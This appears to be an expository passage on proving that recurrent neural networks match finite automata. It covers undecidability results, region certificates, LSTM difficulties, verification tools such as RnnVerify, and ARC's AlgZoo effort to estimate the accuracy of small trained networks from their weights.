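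The proof starts from Siegelmann and Sontag's simulation of a Turing machine. While the network reads a string of a's, its hidden units run the machine. A signal inside the network becomes 1 at the step where the machine halts and is otherwise 0. Chen and colleagues use this signal to raise the score for ending the string. If the machine never halts, the network always gives "a" and "end" a probability of 1/2 each, so the string of $n$ a's has probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. If the machine halts, some strings have a different probability. An algorithm that could decide whether this network is equivalent to a trivial one could therefore decide whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do in general. Finding the smallest equivalent network is impossible for the same reason, because a network with no hidden units is enough exactly when the machine never halts.

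Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, replace the trivial network with a probabilistic automaton. From its single state, the automaton either adds an a to the string or ends it, each with probability 1/2. Equivalence between a network and a PDFA is therefore undecidable under the same assumptions about the network, even for the smallest possible automaton and alphabet. So no algorithm can compute a distance between the two models that is 0 only when they are equivalent.

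Comparing only strings of up to $m$ symbols makes the question decidable, because there are finitely many. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that it is still EXP-hard, meaning that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. But $m$ adds only its number of digits to that size, so a limit of one million adds just 20 binary digits. In the proof there is only one string of each length, so the theorem means roughly that no general method is much faster than running the network for all $m$ steps. It does not show that comparing short strings is hard.

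The networks in these proofs are unlike trained ones, but they need not be large. Siegelmann and Sontag used 886 hidden units to simulate any Turing machine in real time. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a network with layers only four units wide is enough if it is applied repeatedly to its own output.

Marzouk and de la Higuera have more positive results for consistent language models, whose probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1. For these models, with any computable activation function, an algorithm can decide whether any string's probability differs between the network and the automaton by more than a given $c$. It compares the probabilities string by string until the strings checked have a total probability of at least $1-c$ in each model. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most $c$ in both models, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than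 $c$.

This is a weak kind of agreement. If a model treats 0 and 1 as about equally likely, each string of 20 symbols has a probability of about one in a million, so two models could disagree completely about all such strings and still pass with $c = 0.001$. The method also assumes that the network is consistent, meaning that the probabilities of its finite strings add up to 1. Consistency is undecidable for Chen and colleagues' networks, and training does not ensure it. They describe an inconsistent two-layer network at which gradient descent stops.

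For consistent models and strings of limited length, the same comparison is NP-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that this result extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with fixed precision, because the network in their proof ignores the prefix and needs only two bits per number. Since the network is so simple, the difficulty comes from the automaton, which is nondeterministic. It can be in several states at once, and its probability for a string is a sum over many paths. The proof does not cover the deterministic automata that L\* produces.

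None of the undecidability proofs covers a standard LSTM. Chen and colleagues expect the same results to hold for LSTMs, and Marzouk and de la Higuera leave the question open for networks with logistic and tanh units.

These theorems rule out a single algorithm that works for every network, but not a proof about one given network. If a recogniser and an automaton disagree, trying all strings in order of length will eventually reveal a string on which they differ. If they agree, no general method can always confirm it.

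On a real computer, even that obstacle disappears in principle. A network with fixed precision has finitely many states, so a program could follow every reachable pair of a network state and an automaton state and check that their outputs agree. For a network with one 32-bit number and an automaton with two states, there are at most 8.6 billion pairs, which is feasible to check. For an LSTM with 50 units and the same automaton, there could be $2^{3201}$ pairs, so a practical proof has to deal with many hidden states at once.

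### One region for each automaton state

The usual way to do this is to enclose the hidden states in regions. A region certificate gives each automaton state $q$ a region $X_q$ of hidden space. If $f_a$ is the network's update on the symbol $a$, the regions must satisfy three conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
s_{\text{start}} &\in X_{q_0}\\
f_a(X_q) &\subseteq X_{\delta(q,a)} && \text{for every state } q \text{ and symbol } a\\
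y(s) = 1 &\iff q \in F && \text{for every } q \text{ and every } s \in X_q
\end{aligned}
$$

Casey's regions satisfy the middle condition. The same induction as for a state match shows that the network is in the right region after every string, so it always gives the automaton's answer. People who verify computer programs use the same technique for loops and call such a condition an inductive invariant.

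If the automaton is minimal, the regions cannot overlap, because for any two of its states, some continuation separates them. Mapping each vector in $X_q$ to $q$ therefore defines a state match.

Consider a network with one unit and the update

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + 4x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is again 1 for "set", −1 for "clear" and 0 for "keep". It starts at $h = 0.95$ and accepts when $h$ is positive, and the automaton is again the one with the states Set and Clear. Let the region for Set be $[0.9, 1]$ and the region for Clear be $[-1, -0.9]$.

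The starting value is in the first region, and the output is constant on each. That leaves two states and three symbols, or six checks. Because tanh is an increasing function, it is enough to compute the two ends of each interval:

| State before | Symbol | Range of $2h + 4x$ | Range of the new $h$ | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set | set | 5.8 to 6 | 0.9999 to 1 | Set |
| Set | keep | 1.8 to 2 | 0.946 to 0.965 | Set |
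| Set | clear | −2.2 to −2 | −0.976 to −0.964 | Clear |
| Clear | set | 2 to 2.2 | 0.964 to 0.976 | Set |
| Clear | keep | −2 to −1.8 | −0.965 to −0.946 | Clear |
| Clear | clear | −6 to −5.8 | −1 to −0.9999 | Clear |

Every range lies inside the region it has to reach, so the network agrees with the automaton on every string, including strings with a billion keeps in a row. No such regions exist for the forgetting one-unit network, which has 0.9 in place of the 2, and no number of tests could establish the same agreement for it.

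The proof also holds when a computer runs the network in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding changes the new value of $h$ by about a ten-millionth, and that value is always more than 0.04 from the inner edge of its region. At the outer edge, rounding can bring $h$ to exactly 1 or −1, but both values belong to the regions. The margin exists because a keep corrects errors in $h$ by moving it towards about 0.958 if it is positive and towards about −0.958 if it is negative.

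A check can fail even when the network is right. With $[0.97, 1]$ as the region for Set, a keep takes 0.97 to about 0.960, outside the region, although the network is the same as before. The much wider region $[0.1, 1]$, with its mirror image for Clear, passes all six checks. If a network agrees with a minimal automaton, some certificate exists, because $X_q$ can consist of exactly the vectors that the network reaches after prefixes leading to $q$. But there may be infinitely many such vectors, with no simple description, and a useful certificate needs regions simple enough to compute with.

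The simplest choice in more dimensions is a box, with one interval per component. In Elman's network, each new component is an increasing function of a weighted sum, so its exact range over a box is easy to compute. For 100 units, two automaton states and two symbols, this takes 800 sums, one for each end of each interval. If the network has several layers between one state and the next, exact checks can become much slower. Bollig shows that deciding whether a ReLU network can map some point in one region to a point in another is NP-complete.

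One box per automaton state is often not enough. Muškardin and colleagues found that the vectors for one state usually form several separate clouds, and a box around all of them may also contain vectors that belong to another state. To avoid this, each cloud can have its own box. This amounts to proving that the network matches a larger automaton, which Hopcroft's algorithm can reduce.

### Why LSTMs are harder

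An LSTM's new cell value $c_t$ is the old value times the forget gate plus the candidate times the input gate, and the gates and the candidate all depend on the same earlier state. The simplest way to bound $c_t$ is to bound each factor separately and combine the results, but this ignores the links between the gates. Suppose the cell starts at 1, the candidate is always 1, and the gates always satisfy $i = 1 - f$, with $f$ between 0.9 and 1. The cell then stays at exactly 1. If we treat the gates as independent, however, we can conclude only that the cell lies between 0.9 and 1.1 after one step, between 0.81 and 1.2 after two, and between 0.729 and 1.3 after three. An interval that grows this way soon extends beyond any useful region.

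The cell may also lack a useful limit to begin with. The input gate and the candidate are never larger than 1 in size, so

$$|c_t| \le f_t\,|c_{t-1}| + 1 .$$

If the forget gate never exceeds 0.95, a cell that starts at 0 stays between −20 and 20, because $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. If the gate never exceeds 0.99, the limit is 100. When $g$ is tanh, every component of $h$ lies between −1 and 1, so one can compute the gate's largest possible value from the weights. In exact arithmetic this value is always below 1, but it may be very close. If the weighted sum inside the gate can reach 10, the limit on the cell is about 22,000. If the sum can exceed about 18, 32-bit arithmetic can round the gate to exactly 1, and this method gives no limit.

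Forget gates close to 1 make LSTMs good at remembering, but they leave little or no margin for a proof. Suppose that on a keep the candidate is 0 and the forget gate is 0.9999. Each keep then shrinks the cell slightly, so whatever positive lower bound we choose for the Set region, a keep takes a cell at that bound below it. The network does gradually lose the stored value, since a cell that starts at 1 falls to 0.1 after about 23,000 keeps.

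An LSTM that refreshes its stored value is much easier to handle. Suppose the output gate is at 1, so that $h = \tanh(c)$, and on a keep the LSTM sets the input and forget gates to 1/2 and the candidate to $\tanh(4h)$. Let the region for Set be the cell values from 0.8 to 1.1. At the lower end, the candidate is 0.990 and the new cell is $0.4 + 0.495 = 0.895$. At the upper end, the new cell is $0.55 + 0.498 = 1.048$. Both terms increase with the old cell, so a keep maps the whole region into itself. By symmetry, the same holds for the Clear region, from −1.1 to −0.8.

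On a set or a clear, the forget gate only has to be below 0.01, and the input gate and the candidate's magnitude above 0.99. The new cell value is then within about 0.03 of 1 or −1, regardless of which region the old value was in. This one-unit LSTM therefore matches the two-state automaton on inputs of every length. However, ordinary training does not require such a design, and a proof for a network with hundreds of units means finding boxes in hundreds of dimensions that all meet their conditions at once.

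The proof also has to account for rounding. The computed state after each step differs slightly from the exact one, so the computed range has to fit inside the next region with a margin. A large enough margin also covers small differences between machines, such as adding the same numbers in a different order.

Checking one LSTM step means deciding whether a statement about real numbers that involves multiplication and the exponential function is true. Bollig notes that nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide all such statements, a question that goes back to Alfred Tarski. This matters little for a certificate with a margin, because upper and lower estimates of each gate are enough to confirm that a range fits.

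### What verification tools have managed

Most tools for verifying neural networks work on feed-forward networks, which have no memory. The direct way to use them on a recurrent network is to unroll it, making one copy of the network for each step of the input. The copies form one large feed-forward network. Verification time can grow exponentially with network size, so unrolling works only for small networks and short inputs, and the resulting proof doesn't cover inputs with more steps than were unrolled.

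*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids the copies by bounding each memory unit as a function of time. In the paper's example, a single unit adds each input to its stored value and replaces negative results with 0. If every input lies between −3 and 3, the stored value before step $t$ is at most $3(t-1)$. Checking a single step confirms this. If the bound holds before step $t$, the new value is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, so the bound also holds before the next step. The output therefore cannot exceed 15 in the first five steps.

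Their tool, RnnVerify, looks for such bounds automatically. It proposes a slope for each unit, lowers it if the bound is too weak to prove the property, and raises it if the one-step check fails. When a layer has several units, changing one bound can invalidate the others, so the tool uses an optimisation program to find bounds that are all valid together.

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six networks that identify speakers from their voices. Each network had about 220 units, but only one or two layers had memory, with 2, 4 or 8 memory units per layer. They tried to prove that changing every input number by at most 0.01 could not make the runner-up speaker overtake the network's original choice after a set number of steps, between 2 and 20. RnnVerify proved this in 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67%), with a median time of about five seconds, and left the rest undecided. On a smaller network,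 it proved a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

Fewer proofs succeeded as the number of steps grew, because the bounds keep widening over time even when the actual values do not change. Region certificates avoid this because their bounds do not depend on time. RnnVerify also handles only ReLU networks so far, and Jacoby and colleagues leave LSTMs to future work.

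Another family of tools computes the set of all states that the network can reach from a given set. The middle condition of a certificate requires this computation, and an exact result avoids the growing overestimates that simple intervals produce. But *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) notes that exact methods work only for small networks, and that reachable-set methods in general mostly require ReLU or other piecewise linear functions. LSTM gates use curved functions, so most of these methods do not apply to them.

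*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) represents sets of states with hybrid zonotopes, which combine continuous and whole-number variables. It also works backwards, finding the states that can lead into a given set. To check a match with an automaton, one could work backwards from the pairs of states whose outputs disagree and check whether the initial pair can lead to them. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) checks agents with memory against formulas of linear temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "this always holds" or "this eventually happens".

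Some work called verification is closer to testing. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) uses the automata for Tomita languages to test networks on sampled long strings. In an experiment with strings of length 100 to 200, the worst result came from an Elman network on valid strings of the third Tomita language.

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, combine an exact check of an automaton with tests of the network. They start with a property, given as an automaton $A$, and ask whether the network accepts only strings that $A$ accepts. For a network that recognises XML documents, the property might be that a closing tag follows every opening tag at some later point. This is weaker than being valid XML, but a finite automaton can check it. The procedure then runs as follows:

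1. L\* proposes an automaton $H$ for the network.
2. A standard algorithm checks whether $H$ accepts any string that $A$ rejects.
3. If it finds one, the network classifies that string. If the network accepts it too, this is a real violation. If not, $H$ was wrong, and the string goes back to L\* as a counterexample.
4. If there is no such string, random tests look for strings that the network accepts and $H$ rejects. Any such string also goes back to L\*.
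5. If the tests find none, the procedure reports that the property holds.

A violation found this way is certain because the network itself accepted the string. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found violations faster with this method than by random testing or by extracting an automaton and then checking it. The proposed automaton often contained a loop on the path to the error, and repeating the loop gave a family of faulty strings.

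The positive answer is only statistical because the fourth step relies on samples. Their formula requires about 26,500 strings if the acceptable error rate and the acceptable risk are both 1%. If no string fails, the simpler bound for random tests gives the same assurance after 461 strings. Testing full agreement with $A$ requires two runs of the procedure, one for strings the network wrongly accepts and one for strings it wrongly rejects.

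*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to sequences of numbers. Its automata have a finite list of states and a few registers, which can store numbers for comparison with later ones. One example recognises a rising market, in which each peak and each trough is higher than the one before. Its three registers hold the last trough, the last peak and the previous price, and it accepts the sequence 0, −1, 5, 3, 7, 9, 6, 8.

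For such an automaton, Hong and colleagues can decide exactly whether any sequence within a given distance of an accepted one is rejected, by searching for the shortest path through a graph. This takes polynomial time if the number of registers is fixed, but the time grows exponentially with that number. The search covers sequences of every length, including those made by inserting or deleting items. Most tools that analyse a network directly fix the length in advance, so they would miss such cases.

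Hong and colleagues' method uses the network only to label examples, so it works for both LSTMs and transformers. If the search finds a nearby sequence on which the automaton's answer changes, the method runs the network on that sequence too. If the network's answer also changes, the network is certainly not robust there. If the search finds nothing, the automaton is proven robust there, but the guarantee for the network is only statistical and depends on the distribution of the sequences used to compare the two.

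## Judging an explanation when no small automaton fits

A region certificate needs an automaton small enough to write down. Some tasks have no such automaton, and a network that learns one of them can be hard to explain even if it has only a few hundred weights. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less understand has 32 parameters. They have worked extensively on one with 432 parameters but don't fully understand it.

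### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on networks that read $n$ real numbers and give the position of the second largest. These are simple recurrent networks with ReLU units and no bias terms, not LSTMs:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh}h_n .$$

The hidden vector starts at 0. After the last number, the output matrix gives each position a score, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. With $d$ hidden units, the network has $d + d^2 + nd$ parameters.

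No finite set of classes can summarise a prefix exactly for this task. In a three-number sequence, a final 0.35 is the second largest after the prefix (0.5, 0.3) but not after (0.5, 0.4). A suitable next number can separate any two values of the second-largest number, so there are infinitely many classes of equivalent prefixes. A perfect network must keep the largest number so far, the second largest and the positions of both. Rounding the inputs makes the number of classes finite, but with 100 possible input values, the prefixes of nine numbers alone still form more than 300,000 classes.

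The task still has a short exact description. A register automaton like those of Hong and colleagues could store the two numbers in registers and use its finite set of states to record their positions. But a network that makes mistakes can't match that machine exactly, and its hidden units may not store these quantities separately. The method that Michaud and colleagues use to turn small networks into programs doesn't apply directly, because it looks for clusters or a lattice, and running maxima of real numbers form neither.

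### The two smallest networks

The smallest network has two hidden units, reads two numbers and has 10 parameters. It makes a mistake on about one input in 13,000 when the inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution. While analysing it, ARC found weights that make no mistakes at all. If $u$ and $v$ are the values of the two units, these weights give the following update on a new number $x$:

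$$u' = \max(x-(u-v),\,0), \qquad v' = \max((u-v)-x,\,0).$$

After the first number, the units hold $\max(x_0,0)$ and $\max(-x_0,0)$, which together preserve its size and sign. After the second, they hold $u=\max(x_1-x_0,0)$ and $v=\max(x_0-x_1,0)$. The first position's score is $u-v=x_1-x_0$ and the second's is $v-u=x_0-x_1$, so the smaller number, which is the second largest of the two, always gets the higher score.

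The trained network works in almost the same way. One can rescale its units, without changing any answer, so that its input weights are also 1 and −1. The second score minus the first is then $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges around the origin, and each wedge has its own pair of positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$.

In four of the wedges, checking which coefficient is larger proves that every answer is correct. The other two contain the line $x_0=x_1$, where the answer should change. In those two, the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a slightly tilted line. The tilt is about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin, or 1/2,048 in total. Gaussian inputs are equally likely in every direction, so the error rate is this total angle divided by $2\pi$, or about one in 13,000. The calculation takes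 a few operations, while a comparable estimate from random inputs would take tens of thousands of runs.

The next network has four hidden units, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. It has too many linear pieces for a piece-by-piece check to be a satisfying explanation, so ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work. They produced two estimates of its accuracy, which used different amounts of computation and were roughly as efficient as random sampling. They are less sure that they fully understand this network than they are about the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy.

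### A running maximum in two units

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found that two of its units, numbers 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the other 14. If $a$ and $b$ are their values, then after rescaling, their update on a new number $x$ is approximately

$$a' = a+b, \qquad b' = \max(x-(a+b),\,0).$$

The new sum $a'+b'$ is the larger of $x$ and the old sum. The two units therefore store the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative:

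| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Unit 2 alone holds the maximum from one step earlier. Unit 7 compares the newest number with the sum of units 2 and 4, so it shows how far that number falls below the running maximum. Unit 6 uses only unit 2, which does not yet include the previous number. After $t$ numbers, unit 6 is therefore approximately

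$$\max(0, x_0,\dots,x_{t-3},x_{t-1}) - x_{t-1},$$

which leaves out $x_{t-2}$. Unit 1 combines the other four units to leave out $x_{t-3}$ instead.

These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the maximum drops to the second-largest value. For 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7, leaving out 1.1 gives 0.7, and leaving out either of the others gives 1.1. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate, but it needs 22 hidden units, six more than the trained network has.

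The account covers five of the 16 units. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC could not pair most of the trained units with units in the hand-built network. The account's approximations are also a problem. If the recurrent weights of units 2 and 4 had size 1.01 instead of 1, a stored maximum would grow by 1% at every step, or about 9% over nine steps, and could exceed a later number that was larger than the original maximum. An explanation must track such errors through all 16 units to predict how often the network goes wrong.

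### Estimating accuracy without sampling

ARC therefore proposes to judge an explanation by whether it leads to a good mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights. Guessing 10% because there are ten possible answers would count as a mechanistic estimate, but a very poor one. A good one has a mean squared error no larger than that of random sampling with the same amount of computation.

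ARC would consider matching sampling on the 432-parameter network a major breakthrough, and has made it a public challenge. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so sampling ten thousand random inputs takes about 29 million and gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, the challenge measures the error over many versions of the network, produced either by adding noise to the weights or by separate training runs.

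An example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows the difference between deducing and sampling. Suppose there is reason to expect a network's average output to be 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested, out of $2^n$ possible inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, because it has no information about the network's structure that connects those inputs to the others. To give 1, it would need an explanation of why the output is always 1.

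### Surprise accounting

The second standard is how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* measures this in bits, adding the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on to the surprise that remains once we have the explanation. Its example is an eight-input circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

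| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates in the two halves | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate gives TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate makes each of the 256 TRUE outputs less surprising. The full pattern is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the OR of the two halves is always TRUE.

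For the 10-parameter network, ARC's tally is:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten weights and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy wedges;
- 22 bits for the two wedges where the coefficients agree to one part in $2^{11}$, at 11 bits each.

This comes to 40 bits, with almost no surprise remaining, because the calculation gives nearly the exact error rate. ARC calls a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Nobody has measured that number here, but the argument is that 40 bits is plausible because training probably had to make the two coefficients almost equal.

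The standard is stricter for larger networks. The 432-parameter network's weights take up 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, so training can't have stored more information than that. A piece-by-piece explanation needs at least about one bit per linear piece, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with sequence length. Such an explanation could therefore predict the accuracy perfectly and still fail the standard because it takes more bits than the weights.

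### Comparison with a state match

A state match is a much stronger claim than an accuracy estimate. It guarantees that the network gives the automaton's answer on every string, while an accuracy estimate covers only one distribution of inputs and doesn't identify the ones the network gets wrong. But a network can only match a machine that makes the same mistakes. The 432-parameter network is wrong on 4.7% of inputs, so it cannot match the correct register automaton, and a machine that reproduced its mistakes might be no easier to understand than its weights. An accuracy estimate can still account for those mistakes.

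The methods also scale differently with sequence length. A certificate for a finite automaton needs one check per state and symbol, however long the strings are. The running maximum has a similar proof if its weights are exact. If the sum equals the maximum before a step, it still does afterwards, so it does at every length. For random sampling, the work per input grows in proportion to sequence length. Checking every linear piece takes exponentially more computation and exponentially more bits of surprise as sequences get longer. A mechanistic estimate can compete with sampling on long sequences only if it uses structure that covers many pieces at once, as the symmetries did for the 32-parameter network.

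### Is an accuracy estimate an explanation?

One objection is that someone could receive an excellent estimate of 95.3% and learn nothing about running maxima. ARC largely accepts this. Its researchers expect the structure of large networks to be too complex for people to understand, so an explanation might be as long as the network and just as unreadable. They want an algorithm to be able to use the explanation even if no person can, so the objection still holds for someone who wants a diagram to read. *AlgZoo* describes this approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

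The standard also has a loophole, because an "explanation" could simply state the network's accuracy. ARC closes it by requiring the same explanation to work for a family of randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation also can't be much longer than the network's description, which prevents it from listing all the answers.

Another objection is that only a proof gives real assurance. ARC replies that a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between all parts of a network, even parts unrelated to the behaviour in question. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer that finds the largest of several numbers, and their shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. An estimate that assumed the leftover terms had no hidden structure came much closer to the true accuracy. But such an estimate can be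 wrong if the terms have structure nobody has noticed, so it does not replace a proof where one is available.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by one of ARC's researchers, acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. It also says that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Deliberately obfuscated weights might hide their structure from any practical analysis, so the group plans to watch the structure form during training.

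### Later attempts on the 432-parameter network

Two readers posted partial explanations in the online discussion of *AlgZoo*. The first looked at units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the input each receives from the hidden vector is close to

$$a(\delta)\,M_t + b(\delta)\max(S_t, 0),$$

where $M_t$ and $S_t$ are the largest and second-largest numbers so far, $\delta$ is the number of steps since the largest appeared, and each unit has its own coefficients. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, though closer to 0.95 on some subsets. This resembles the register automaton, with two stored numbers and a position from a short list. But the formula came mostly from observing the units, not from their weights, and it doesn't show how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

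The second reader, Martin Keane, found that disabling almost any unit badly reduced accuracy, so the 11 units that ARC left unexplained are not redundant. In Keane's account, the hidden vector moves along a spiral as the network reads, and the output weights turn its angle into a position. A shift about a quarter of the size distinguishes sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second largest does.

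A commenter in the discussion asked Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which ReLU units are active at each step. With that pattern fixed, every step is linear, and the steps after the second of the two numbers combine into one matrix. Each ordered pair of positions has its own matrix, so there are 90 for ten positions. Keane was not sure that this met the request, and the analysis does not include an accuracy estimate.

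Keane found that the network's accuracy rose to 100% when he set every input except the two largest to zero. The matrices cover inputs of this kind, so even a perfect description of those inputs would predict 100% accuracy, not 95.3%. The mistakes come from the other eight numbers, so an estimate of accuracy has to account for how often those numbers change the answer.

Estimation without sampling has worked better on a different kind of network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study feed-forward networks with random weights. Starting from the known distribution of the inputs, they compute each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Cumulants include means, covariances and higher-order measures of how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. On networks with 256 units per layer, and with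 the same amount of computation, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the version that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling.

Rare events are the main practical reason for wanting such estimates, and the method is especially good at estimating their probabilities. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. Most sets of that many samples would not contain the event even once.

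The 432-parameter network is a poor candidate for this method because it is narrow and trained, and it applies the same weights ten times. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for random networks the error shrinks like $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ here is the width and $K$ is the highest order of cumulant tracked. With four layers of 256 units and $K=3$, this factor is about 0.000004. With ten steps and 16 units, it is 0.24, so tracking more cumulants would help little even if the weights were random. ARC also expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random feed-forward ones, because reusing weights lets more complex structure arise.

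ARC has since opened a contest to improve these estimates, again for random feed-forward networks. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk from 31 August, Hilton (2026) still calls full interpretation of the small trained networks "remarkably challenging" and proposes matching the accuracy of sampling as an intermediate target.
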